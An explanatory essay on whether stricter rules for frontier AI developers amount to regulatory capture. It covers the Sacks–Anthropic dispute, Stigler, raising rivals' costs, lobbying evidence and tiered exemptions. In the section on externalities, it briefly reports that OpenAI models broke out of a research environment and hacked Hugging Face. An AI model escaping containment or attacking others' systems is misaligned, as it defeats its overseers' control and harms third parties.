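# Regulatory Capture and Stricter Rules for Frontier AI Developers

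## What does it mean to call frontier AI rules regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, trucking and broadcasting. In recent years politicians, investors and commentators have applied it to artificial intelligence, especially to laws that put their heaviest duties on the few companies building the most capable models. Some of those companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have asked for such laws, and critics suspect that the laws would shield them from competition. Defenders of the laws respond that the companies building the riskiest systems should have the heaviest duties.

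### The charge against Anthropic

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay arguing against people who play down how disruptive AI could be. David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, responded on X a day later by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

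The attack came two weeks after Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a California law on transparency and whistleblower protection. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the law publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic would have preferred one federal standard, and had backed a state law only because Congress had not produced one. He said simple rules with thresholds that protect startups could help the whole ecosystem, and compared disclosure by AI companies to the labels on food and medicine.

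A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual gross revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. The proposal makes it less likely that Anthropic wanted to burden startups with paperwork. But Anthropic may have been more worried about larger rivals, or may have proposed the exemption to help the bill pass. Amodei had anticipated the accusation, and KQED quotes him saying that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it.

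Both sides have a financial interest in the dispute. Anthropic sells frontier models and would gain from having fewer rivals. According to tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*, Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invested in the AI startup Vultron in July 2025, although he and the fund say they have sold most of their AI holdings. Vice President JD Vance had already made a similar argument in Paris in February 2025, suggesting that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

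The dispute resumed in 2026 over much stricter proposals. In August Sacks attacked a plan for a federal body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American motor-vehicle offices known for their queues, and predicted that it would end in "pure regulatory capture", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). On 9 September, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, OpenAI published an essay calling for mandatory national safety rules. Within days Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which urged the leading companies to slow down and the government to regulate all of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed.

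Sacks replied on 13 September, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces at length. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were a duopoly and could slow down without anybody's permission if they thought their unreleased models were too dangerous. If they made their preferred regulatory framework a condition of slowing down, he said, that would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". A passage in Amodei's essay, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, offers the counterargument that regulation also covers companies that refuse to cooperate voluntarily. The magazine sided with Sacks.

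On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for legislation. They include mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations that the agencies license, and a government power to block a model's training as well as its sale. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) repeated the capture charge the next day. The charge was worded as it had been in October 2025, but it now applied to different rules. A duty to publish safety protocols, with an exemption for smaller companies, leaves everyone free to enter the market. A power to stop a company from training a model lets the government decide who may compete, which is much closer to what the classic theory of capture describes.

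### Stigler's theory

The classic theory comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. Government has a power to coerce that no firm has, and an industry can use that power to obtain cash subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices.

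An industry seeking government help has reason to prefer a barrier to entry over a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, while a barrier keeps the gains with the firms already there. Stigler therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. His best-known example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed a single new trunk airline between its creation in 1938 and the time he wrote. In his account, voters put up with such arrangements because each voter loses too little to study the matter, while the industry has a great deal at stake.

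He also gave the example of Texas and Louisiana, which in the early 1930s limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Protecting the railways from competition easily explains the difference. Road safety hardly does, since serving a second station doesn't make a truck more dangerous.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in Stigler's paper, and that its statistical evidence was thin. Stigler found that states where railways hauled freight over longer distances, and so competed less with trucks, allowed heavier trucks. He took this as evidence of railway influence. But sparsely populated states would have long hauls anyway, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared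 only about the public might have set the same limits. Within about a decade of Stigler's paper, the United States deregulated airlines and trucking, which fits poorly with a theory that incumbents get the barriers they want.

Stigler observed that small firms have more weight in politics than in the market, a point that rarely comes up in the debate over AI rules but probably should. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent. An exemption for AI startups fits that pattern. Because small firms also have votes and allies in the legislature, such an exemption could appear even in a bill that incumbents wanted for their own benefit. Anthropic's support for the exemption in SB 53 is therefore only modest evidence against the charge of regulatory capture.

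### Capture in two directions

Stigler wrote about industries that want rules, but many industries want to get rid of rules and can influence regulation to do so. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture broadly enough to include both. On their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by intent and action, repeatedly shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, so a benefit the industry did not seek does not count.

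Entrenching capture adds or shapes rules so that they keep competitors out. The airline board is the textbook case. In this kind of capture, we would expect an incumbent (a company already established at the front of the market) to ask for the rule and defend it against repeal, while challengers (smaller or newer companies that could take its business) complain.

Weakening capture, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, removes, dilutes or blocks rules that would constrain the industry. Their example is two federal banking regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which in the 1990s and early 2000s declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised. This overriding of state law by federal law is called pre-emption. The theory predicts that incumbents seeking this kind of capture will fight the stricter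 rule or ask a higher level of government for a milder one, and that smaller firms may well join them, since weaker rules save all of them money.

So the two kinds of capture predict opposite lobbying on the same bill. If an observer infers entrenching capture whenever a company supports a rule and weakening capture whenever it opposes one, no lobbying record could contradict the theory. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, judge that pressure to shrink regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it. Their judgement covers American industry in general, so it cannot establish what Anthropic is doing. But it does mean that companies ask for stricter rules less often than they resist them, and that anyone worried about capture should also look at the companies fighting the bill.

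### Tiers, thresholds and audits

Most of the disputed rules are tiered regimes, in which duties grow stricter as a developer or a model passes stated thresholds. Lawmakers can base these thresholds on revenue, spending, what a model can do, or the amount of computation used to train it. SB 53 combines two of these, revenue above $500 million and very large computing power, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. Such laws target frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, though each law defines the term in its own way.

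Training compute needs a little arithmetic. A language model contains a vast number of adjustable values, its parameters, and training consists of nudging them again and again as the model works through text. Engineers count the work in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations for every parameter and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. An imaginary model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would need about

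6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This number appeals to legislators because a company can calculate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Its drawback is that it measures effort, and engineers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same effort.

In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether a developer does what the law or its own safety policy says it should, such as running the tests it promised and guarding its models against theft. Testing the model itself, for instance to see whether it can help somebody build a weapon, is a separate task, though an independent evaluator may do both. Amodei's September essay went further and proposed giving outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops inside the companies.

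### The two claims

Critics argue that such regimes would entrench incumbents even without a conspiracy. An audit costs about the same whether a company has fifty employees or five thousand, so it burdens a small challenger more, as Erick Erickson argued in a September Townhall column that, by his own account, Anthropic's model Claude wrote almost entirely. He added that legal liability for harm, which Amodei's essay left out, by contrast grows with what a product does. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points to a motive for incumbents to seek regulation. Competition has cut the quality-adjusted price of generative AI by roughly 80 per cent since 2023, and firms under such pressure have often sought protection from the state. Lawmakers also rely on these firms when drafting definitions, because the firms understand the technology better than any legislator, and the challengers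 who would object may not exist yet. An exemption for small companies helps only until one of them grows large enough to be a serious competitor. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technologies to general law on fraud, injury and contract, which applies to everyone and is harder for incumbents to shape.

Defenders of these rules argue that if a new model can find flaws in critical software or help to make a pathogen, a company at the frontier will be the first to find out. A rule that covers those companies therefore covers most of the risk while leaving thousands of smaller firms alone. They also argue that the tiers put costs on the companies they supposedly favour, which must pay for tests, reports and auditors while a startup below the threshold pays nothing. Voluntary promises are no substitute, in their view, because a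 company that keeps them loses ground to one that does not, and because each company decides for itself when keeping them costs too much. Defenders would expect careful companies to support sensible rules, since those companies already bear much of the cost and would like their rivals to bear it too. They can add that "capture" is a convenient accusation for companies that want no rules at all, and that blocking a law the public needs is also capture.

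### Motive, benefit and the public interest

Much of the dispute comes from treating three separate questions as one: why a rule's supporters want it, whom it benefits, and whether it serves the public. Sacks's October 2025 post ran these questions together in two sentences. His charge of "fear-mongering" is about motive, and his claim of damage to startups is about who gains and loses. Even if he was right on both counts, the law might still have served the public.

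Evidence from outside the companies leans towards their motives being sincere. After years of covering corporate spin, Albergotti (2025) wrote in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". This is one reporter's impression, but R Street, which thinks the rules would entrench incumbents, also grants that many safety advocates mean what they say. It borrows a model from the economist Bruce Yandle, named after the Baptists and bootleggers who both favoured bans on selling alcohol. The Baptists wanted sobriety and the bootleggers wanted customers, but these different motives led to the same law, which the Baptists made respectable.

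If that is right, sincerity is a poor defence against the charge that a rule shuts out competitors, though it may still be a defence against the charge of capture. Carpenter and Moss insist on intent, so they would call a rule that honest people wrote, but that happens to drive small firms out of business, bad but not captured. R Street would still call it captured. The disagreement hardly matters to a legislator deciding how to vote, because the small firms go out of business either way. It matters more when she decides how far to trust a draft that came from a company's lawyers.

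A rule can also benefit large firms and still serve the public. The economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, has noted that large firms can more easily afford to prove a new drug safe and effective than small ones can (Conversable Economist, 2022). Patients may still be better off because that proof is required. Stigler tended to assume that whatever helped an industry hurt the public, and Carrigan and Coglianese fault him for assuming what he needed to show.

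Moss and Carpenter express the point algebraically, with B as the benefits of a rule, K as its ordinary costs, and C as the value lost to industry influence. The rule is worth keeping as long as B − K − C is greater than the value of the best alternative, which may be no rule at all. Proof that Anthropic bent a bill in its own favour would show that C is above zero. Showing that the bill should fail would also require some estimate of B, which depends on how dangerous the models are. Sacks and Clark disagreed about that danger before either of them mentioned capture.

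## When does a costly rule help the firms that must obey it?

A rule that costs a company money can still raise its profit if it costs the company's rivals more. Economists are therefore suspicious when a company asks for such a rule, even though the request can look public-spirited. The rule raises every firm's costs, but it may also lead firms that cannot afford the new cost to close and keep others from entering the market. Their customers then buy from the firms that remain. An incumbent gains if its profit on those extra customers is greater than its own compliance costs.

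### Three firms and an audit

Suppose three AI developers have annual revenues of $50 billion, $1 billion and $20 million, and a new law requires each to pay for a yearly safety audit costing $10 million. (The numbers are invented, and real compliance costs vary considerably between laws.) The audit takes 0.02 per cent of the largest firm's revenue, 1 per cent of the middle firm's and 50 per cent of the smallest firm's, so the smallest firm will probably close.

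Suppose also that the leader keeps 50 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. It recovers the cost of the audit once it wins $20 million in new sales. That is the smallest firm's entire revenue, so even if the leader won all of that firm's customers, it would only break even. But $20 million is just 2 per cent of the middle firm's revenue. Most of the leader's potential gain therefore comes from slowing down the middle firm or deterring new challengers.

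If the rule exempted every firm with revenue below $500 million, the smallest firm would pay nothing and survive. The middle firm would still pay 1 per cent of its revenue, fifty times the leader's share, so the leader would keep its advantage over the competitor that matters more to it. But a 1 per cent cost is unlikely to close a healthy company, so the exemption would remove the clearest case of exclusion and leave a modest handicap. The smallest firm would face that handicap too if it grew to $500 million in revenue, because the audit would then cost it 2 per cent of its revenue.

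Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what a firm can afford. A startup with $20 million in sales can easily pay for a $10 million audit if it has raised $2 billion from investors, and companies that train very large models tend to have investors.

### Raising rivals' costs

The general theory comes from *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), a short paper about antitrust law. It argues that a firm could do better by raising its rivals' costs than by predatory pricing, which worried lawyers at the time. In predatory pricing, a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals go bankrupt and then raises its prices. This is expensive, because the large firm loses money on more sales than its victims do, and it might not work. A firm that raises its rivals' costs gives up no profit in the short run, and it benefits even if no rival closes, because a rival with higher costs immediately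 produces less. Salop and Scheffman gave mandatory product standards as an example, since a standard could exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the market price, and a fringe of small firms that take the price as given. Suppose a rule adds m dollars to the cost of each extra unit that the fringe produces, while the dominant firm keeps its output constant. The fringe cuts back and the price rises by some amount, Δp. If the fringe supplies s more units for every dollar on the price, its output falls by s(m − Δp). If customers buy d fewer units for every dollar on the price, their purchases fall by d × Δp. The two reductions have to be equal, so

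Δp = m × s / (s + d).

The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. If m is $4, s is 3 and d is 1, the price rises by $3, and the dominant firm profits from any rule that costs it less than $3 a unit. If customers would stop buying at the slightest price increase, d is very large, the price hardly rises, and the strategy fails.

This model does not transfer directly to AI audits, because it concerns the cost of producing one more unit. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional literature concentrated on such variable costs. An audit is a fixed compliance cost. It does not raise the cost of serving one more customer, so a challenger that has paid for its audit has no reason to cut output or raise prices. A fixed cost helps the leader only if it makes rivals close, keeps them from entering, or uses up money they would have spent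 on competing. The immediate gain that made the theory attractive to antitrust lawyers is therefore mostly missing, and anyone who claims that audits entrench incumbents needs to say which firms would close or stay out.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists, which R Street applies to AI, explains how such a rule could attract enough support to pass. The theory's name comes from alcohol bans that closed bars and liquor stores only on Sundays. Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that many of them already knew it, and that some of the industries they regulated feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

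Yandle also thought that regulators prefer simple rules that apply to everybody, because such rules leave fewer decisions to get wrong and are easier to enforce. Uniform rules like the one in the audit example weigh most on small firms, and a regulator may choose one for convenience even if nobody has lobbied for it.

Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle added that bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its principle. A bootlegger wants legal bars shut on Sundays but doesn't want people to stop drinking that day. Yandle listed details that should make observers suspicious, including stricter requirements for new plants than for old ones and rules that prescribe a particular technology. His worst example was a 1977 requirement that every new coal-fired power station install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Producers of dirty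 coal in the eastern United States were delighted, and so were most environmental groups.

By this test, the AI tiers look better than the critics suggest, because they put the stricter duties on established companies. An AI law would look worse if it required testing for new models but exempted those already on sale.

Yandle's most useful example for the AI debate is the protection of the northern spotted owl. In the early 1990s, court decisions and federal rules restricted logging in the Pacific Northwest to protect the bird. The timber company Weyerhaeuser said it had restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land. But the restrictions also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging, and lumber prices rose sharply. Weyerhaeuser earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, 81 per cent more than a year earlier. So the restrictions imposed a cost on Weyerhaeuser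 but took far more timber supply away from everyone else.

That is a good illustration of the mechanism, but Yandle does not show that Weyerhaeuser lobbied for the restrictions. A windfall of this kind is not capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. Yandle also remarks that once someone has explained the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to be "everywhere". This is a weakness of the theory as well as a strength, because almost any rule makes money for somebody. If a company profits from an AI safety law, that is a reason to examine the law's details, but not much evidence about why the law passed.

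### Which firms gain, and which firms lobby

If large firms gain from fixed costs, they should support stricter rules more often than small firms do. In *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2024) worked out when this should happen and then looked for it in American lobbying records.

The model is an economy of many firms that differ in productivity, each selling its own version of a product. The government can impose a rule that reduces some harm, such as pollution, but raises the fixed cost of selling, the cost of each unit, or both. The model represents lobbying by having the government give some weight to company profits.

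If the rule raises only the cost of each unit, and does so by the same proportion for everyone, then prices go up together and each surviving firm's profit stays where it was. No firm has a reason to lobby for it. If the rule raises fixed costs, the least productive firms leave and their customers spread out among the survivors. A large survivor picks up more of these customers than a small one but pays the same bill. In the simplest version, where the bill is identical for everybody, a firm gains from a slightly stricter rule if

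its revenue / the smallest survivor's revenue > κ / (κ − σ + 1).

Here σ measures how readily customers switch between products, and κ is lower when a few firms are far more productive than the rest. With σ = 3 and κ = 4, the right-hand side is 2, so firms with more than twice the revenue of the smallest survivor gain. This dividing line works out to be the average revenue of all the survivors, so firms above the average gain and firms below it lose.

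The model leaves out innovation, and the number of firms that try to enter stays the same however strict the rule is. Both innovation and entry matter a lot in AI, and critics of AI regulation worry largely that it will prevent inventions and keep new companies from starting.

Macedoni and Weinberger began with almost 2.3 million lobbying reports from 1999 to 2020, which American law requires lobbyists to file. They kept the 127,850 that dealt with relevant kinds of regulation and came from companies with published accounts. The reports rarely have a box for "in favour" or "against", and searching for those words is error-prone. One company reported supporting a resolution in Congress that disapproved of a federal finding on greenhouse gases, so it was opposing regulation. The economists therefore read 3,086 reports themselves and judged that 1,434 supported stricter rules, 387 opposed them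 and 1,265 were unclear. They used these judgements to train two statistical classifiers, which agreed with the human reading of held-back reports 81 and 86 per cent of the time, and ran both on the full set.

Larger companies supported stricter rules more often, and the pattern was stronger in concentrated industries. Companies with a lot of physical capital or debt tended to oppose them, perhaps because they find it harder to adapt. In the preferred comparison, among companies in the same sector and year, doubling a company's sales raised the probability of support by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A later version, *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2026), used over 20,000 reports and found a much larger effect. In an article about that research, Macedoni and Weinberger reported that a company at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely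 to support stricter rules than a company at the 25th percentile with equal capital. They also checked whether large companies were lobbying to shape the rules, advertise their quality or improve their reputation, and found that none of these explained the pattern.

The two versions use different samples, so their estimates are not directly comparable. I would still trust the direction of the result more than its size if human readers and classifiers had not differed so much in the earlier version. When people read the reports, about 79 per cent of those with a clear position supported regulation, compared with about 97 per cent when the classifiers read the full set. It seems unlikely that support among American companies is that high, and the classifiers may have been reading vague reports as supportive.

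The sample also consists of companies that publish accounts and lobby in Washington. It includes hardly any private startups, the firms that critics of AI rules worry about most.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Macedoni and Weinberger take their leading example from the tobacco industry. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over how companies make and market cigarettes. The law required expensive testing and reporting, and restricted advertising. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, supported it, and critics named it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Officials at rival companies told the Associated Press (2009) that the bill could lock in Philip Morris's market share. The company had 50.4 per cent of the American market at the end of 2008, according to *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner.

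The bill also had "Baptists," who backed it on moral grounds. A speech in the Congressional Record (2009) claimed that more than 1,000 health and faith groups supported it.

Fixed costs explain this case less well than they first appear to. The companies that objected loudest were R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, which The Washington Times (2009) identified as the second and third largest in the country. They could afford lawyers and laboratories. The bill also had a special category for small manufacturers, intended to help them comply. The limits on advertising are a more likely explanation for the split. If nobody can advertise, smokers keep buying the brand they already know, and more of them knew Marlboro than any other brand. Even a rich company in second place then loses its best way to catch up.

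A rule can favour the leading firm without imposing large compliance costs, by making it harder for customers to change their minds. For AI, this suggests looking at rules that slow down new products as well as the cost of audits.

### Adding a delay

Return to the three developers, keep the exemption below $500 million, and add a rule that each covered firm must wait 60 days before releasing a new model. Suppose the new model would bring in 20 per cent of a firm's annual revenue, and that sales missed during the wait never come back. The delay then costs

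20% × 60/365 ≈ 3.3% of revenue.

This share is the same for the leader and the middle firm, so the delay does not favor the larger of the two. It does give the exempt firm an advantage over both.

| Annual revenue | Audit for everyone | Audit, exempt below $500m | Same exemption, audit and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% | 3.31% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% | 4.29% |
| $20 million | 50% | 0% | 0% |

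In general, a firm with revenue R that pays a fixed cost F and loses a share v of its revenue bears a burden of F/R + v. A rule entrenches the leader when

F/R + v for its rivals > F/R + v for the leader.

If v is the same for both firms, it cancels out, and only the fixed cost matters. If a rival is exempt, its side of the inequality is zero and the rule works against the leader. The relevant rivals are those that could take the leader's customers, now or in a few years. If they are about the leader's size, a $10 million audit has almost no effect on how the firms compete.

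A rule can entrench the leader while reducing its profit. In the last column of the table, the middle firm still bears the heavier burden, so the leader's relative position improves slightly. But the delay costs the leader about $1.64 billion in sales, or $820 million in profit at 50 cents on the dollar. To recover that and the cost of the audit, it would need nearly $1.7 billion in new sales, which is more than its two rivals' combined sales. It would lose money even if both rivals closed and all their customers switched to it. Such a company would therefore need a reason other than shutting out these two rivals to support the delay, such as a concern about safety or a wish to slow down a competitor of its own size.

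This result assumes that the delay affects both firms equally, which may not be true. If all of a challenger's revenue would come from the new model, a 60-day delay could cost it 16.4 per cent of a year's revenue, while the leader still has older models to sell. If the challenger's model is the better one, the delay also gives the leader two months to catch up. A delay for "all covered firms" can therefore favour the leader, much as the advertising limits favoured Marlboro.

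### Gains that need no excluded rival

Incumbents can also profit from a rule even when all their rivals survive. Salop and Scheffman show that a cost increase that falls equally on all firms can raise industry profit if newcomers cannot easily enter, customers have few alternatives, and the cost of producing an extra unit rises by more than the average cost. The price then rises by more than the rule costs. An audit does not meet the last condition because it adds nothing to the cost of an extra unit.

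An official mark of safety is a more plausible benefit for AI companies. A hospital or bank cannot easily judge whether a model is safe, and may prefer one that a licensed evaluator has passed. If the mark brings the leader $20 million in extra sales, the audit has paid for itself. But if hospitals will buy only from developers that have the mark, a startup covered by the small-firm exemption must either give up those customers or volunteer for an audit that costs half its revenue.

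Lawmakers can try to withhold this benefit. The 2009 tobacco law forbids companies to tell consumers that a cigarette is safer because the FDA regulates it. That makes sense for cigarettes, but a similar ban would be odd for claims about a test meant to find out which AI models are safe.

Legal protection could be worth more than a mark. Suppose the leader faces a 1 per cent chance each year of having to pay $10 billion in damages for harm that its model causes, an expected cost of $100 million a year. If passing the audit gave it a complete defence in court, the audit would be worth its $10 million price regardless of any effect on competitors. The $20 million firm has less to gain, because a $10 billion judgment would bankrupt it and it can lose only what it owns. Liability protection is therefore worth most to the largest companies, even when a law offers it to every firm on the same terms.

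The tobacco law also protected companies through pre-emption. According to *Compromise or Capitulation?*, an article critical of the law, it took away the power of states and cities to set their own product standards, except for fire safety. States had earlier used that power to require cigarettes less likely to start fires, while the industry blocked federal action. Pre-emption helps every tobacco company, large or small, by removing state and local rules that might have been stricter. The law could therefore contain both entrenching capture, in its advertising limits, and weakening capture, in its pre-emption clause. An AI bill could likewise combine audits that burden challengers with a clause that shields the whole industry from state law or lawsuits.

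## Why might stricter duties for frontier developers be good governance?

Defenders of tiered regimes argue that AI models can harm people who never chose to use them. They add that the possible harm grows as models become more capable, and that new dangers appear first in the most capable models. They also argue that few companies build such models and that those companies can best afford scrutiny. A legislature that accepts all these premises has a good reason to put its heaviest duties on those companies, whether or not they asked for them.

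### What each premise needs

If a model gives its users bad advice, they can switch to a better one, and the developer loses money. But if a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer and the developer may lose nothing. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality. Defenders of stricter duties need cases in which AI harmed outsiders and the developer did not bear the full loss. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, so it bore some of the loss itself.

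Showing that harm grows with capability is harder. The best evidence would come from testing stronger and weaker models on the same dangerous task, and from comparing how much attackers and defenders gain, since a model that finds software flaws also helps the people who fix them. Kahn reports that OpenAI found "critical" cybersecurity risks in its Astra model, but OpenAI made that judgement under its own safety framework.

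If danger grows with general capability, it will usually appear first in the most capable models. A law aimed only at the frontier then gives society about as much warning time as weaker models take to catch up.

The number of companies is easier to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put it at five to ten in the United States. A frontier system there cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. Those costs could fall, so somebody would have to repeat the count regularly.

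There is also decent evidence that large companies find compliance easier. Bradford's 2004 article on small-business exemptions, *Does Size Matter*, cites an estimate that American firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal regulation in 2000, 60 per cent more than larger firms. But a company's ability to pay for an audit doesn't justify requiring one, since the audit may be useless. This premise therefore only helps to decide who should bear a duty that the other premises have already justified.

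### An early proposal and its own warnings

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and detailed version of this argument. Three of its six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The paper said that the models then in use did not yet seem able to cause severe harm to public safety, but it argued against waiting for one that could. Its reasons were that dangerous abilities might appear unexpectedly, that developers could not reliably prevent misuse after release, and that models might spread quickly beyond anyone's control.

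They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report frontier projects, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences to release or even develop a model. A developer that could not confidently reduce a model's severe risks should not release the model and should consider deleting it.

In the same paper, Anderljung and colleagues made much of the case against their own proposal. They warned that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies. They also expected regulators to depend on industry expertise, which could bias the rules in the industry's favour, and worried that governments might abuse a power to stop AI projects. Their remedies included action against abuses of market dominance, institutions able to resist private interests, and advice from universities and civil society. They gave each remedy about a sentence, so the paper identifies the danger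 of capture but offers little detail on how to avoid it.

### When should the rules depend on size?

Even if a rule does more good than harm overall, it may be wasteful to apply it to every firm. The standard economic analysis is *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985). In its model, a regulator taxes firms to reduce a harm such as pollution, and collecting the tax costs both the firm and the regulator money. If compliance is proportionately cheaper for large firms, lighter treatment of small ones can sometimes make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

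Bradford derives a simple rule for where to draw the line. Suppose that a regulation has a fixed compliance cost, F, plus a cost of a for each unit of a firm's size, and that it prevents harm worth b for each unit. Regulating a firm of size S is wasteful if

F + aS > bS, which means that S < F / (b − a).

To apply this to AI, suppose that an audit costs $10 million plus half a cent per dollar of the developer's revenue, and prevents harm worth 2.5 cents per dollar. (These numbers are invented, like those in the three-firm example.) The threshold should then be

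$10 million / (0.025 − 0.005) = $500 million.

For a developer with $1 billion in revenue, the audit costs $15 million and prevents $25 million of harm. For one with $20 million in revenue, it costs $10.1 million and prevents only $500,000 of harm. Exempting the smaller developer would be sensible even if nobody cared about competition.

The result depends on smaller firms doing less harm. That is plausible for factory smoke, but a developer with hardly any revenue could still release a model that helps someone build a weapon. Bradford says the right measure of size depends on the rule's purpose, such as employees for a minimum wage or output for pollution. For AI, the natural measure would be closer to capability than revenue. He also points out that the administrative costs of exemptions can make them a bad idea in some cases, and that a regulator can impose graduated duties instead of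 choosing between full regulation and none.

### Harm can move to exempt firms

Exemptions also change how firms behave. Kaplow's *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2017) gives several examples, including American companies that stayed small to avoid stricter financial reporting, and small Chinese manufacturers that faced less regulation and produced a disproportionate share of water pollution.

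In Kaplow's model, firms differ in efficiency, and the rule covers only those whose output exceeds a threshold. The most efficient firms exceed the threshold and obey the rule. Less efficient firms hold their output exactly at the threshold to avoid the rule, and the least efficient would produce less than that anyway. If the government raises the threshold, some regulated firms cut their output to become exempt, but each unit they still produce does more harm.

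Suppose a regulated firm makes 100 units, each causing $1 of harm, and would cut production to 60 units to become exempt. If each unregulated unit causes $3 of harm, total harm rises from $100 to $180. If each causes $1.50, total harm falls to $90. An exemption can therefore reduce harm even when a firm cuts production to avoid the rule.

Kaplow finds that, under some conditions, the best policy is to exempt no firms from a rule, however expensive the rule is. A firm that is just willing to shrink to qualify for an exemption saves as much in compliance costs as it loses in profit on the sales it gives up, so only the change in harm matters. The exemption also lets less efficient firms enter or expand, and the harm they cause may exceed the value of what they make.

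Kaplow differs from Brock and Evans partly because they assume the regulator can observe each firm's true efficiency, while he assumes it can observe only output. He also deliberately leaves out competition concerns, which are the main reason for exempting AI challengers. His model therefore shows the loss of safety an exemption might cause, but a legislature would have to weigh that loss against the value of having more competitors.

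The effect of a threshold for AI developers depends on what they must cut to stay below it. Staying below a compute threshold means training with less computation, which will often produce a less capable and less dangerous model. Revenue is a good guide to who can pay for an audit, but a revenue threshold is easier to avoid because a developer can keep a dangerous model and sell less of it.

### Regulating companies instead of models

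Ball and Ramakrishnan think compute and revenue are both incomplete tests of which companies should face stricter rules. They propose a test based on spending, which would cover any company that spends more than, for illustration, $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. (Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office.) A spending test would cover a well-funded startup with few sales, which a revenue test would miss. They take no position on whether the duties should be as light as disclosure or as heavy as those on nuclear power plants.

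Ball and Ramakrishnan's main complaint about compute thresholds concerns SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released a preview of o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, which gained capability by using more computation after training to work through a problem at length before answering. o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

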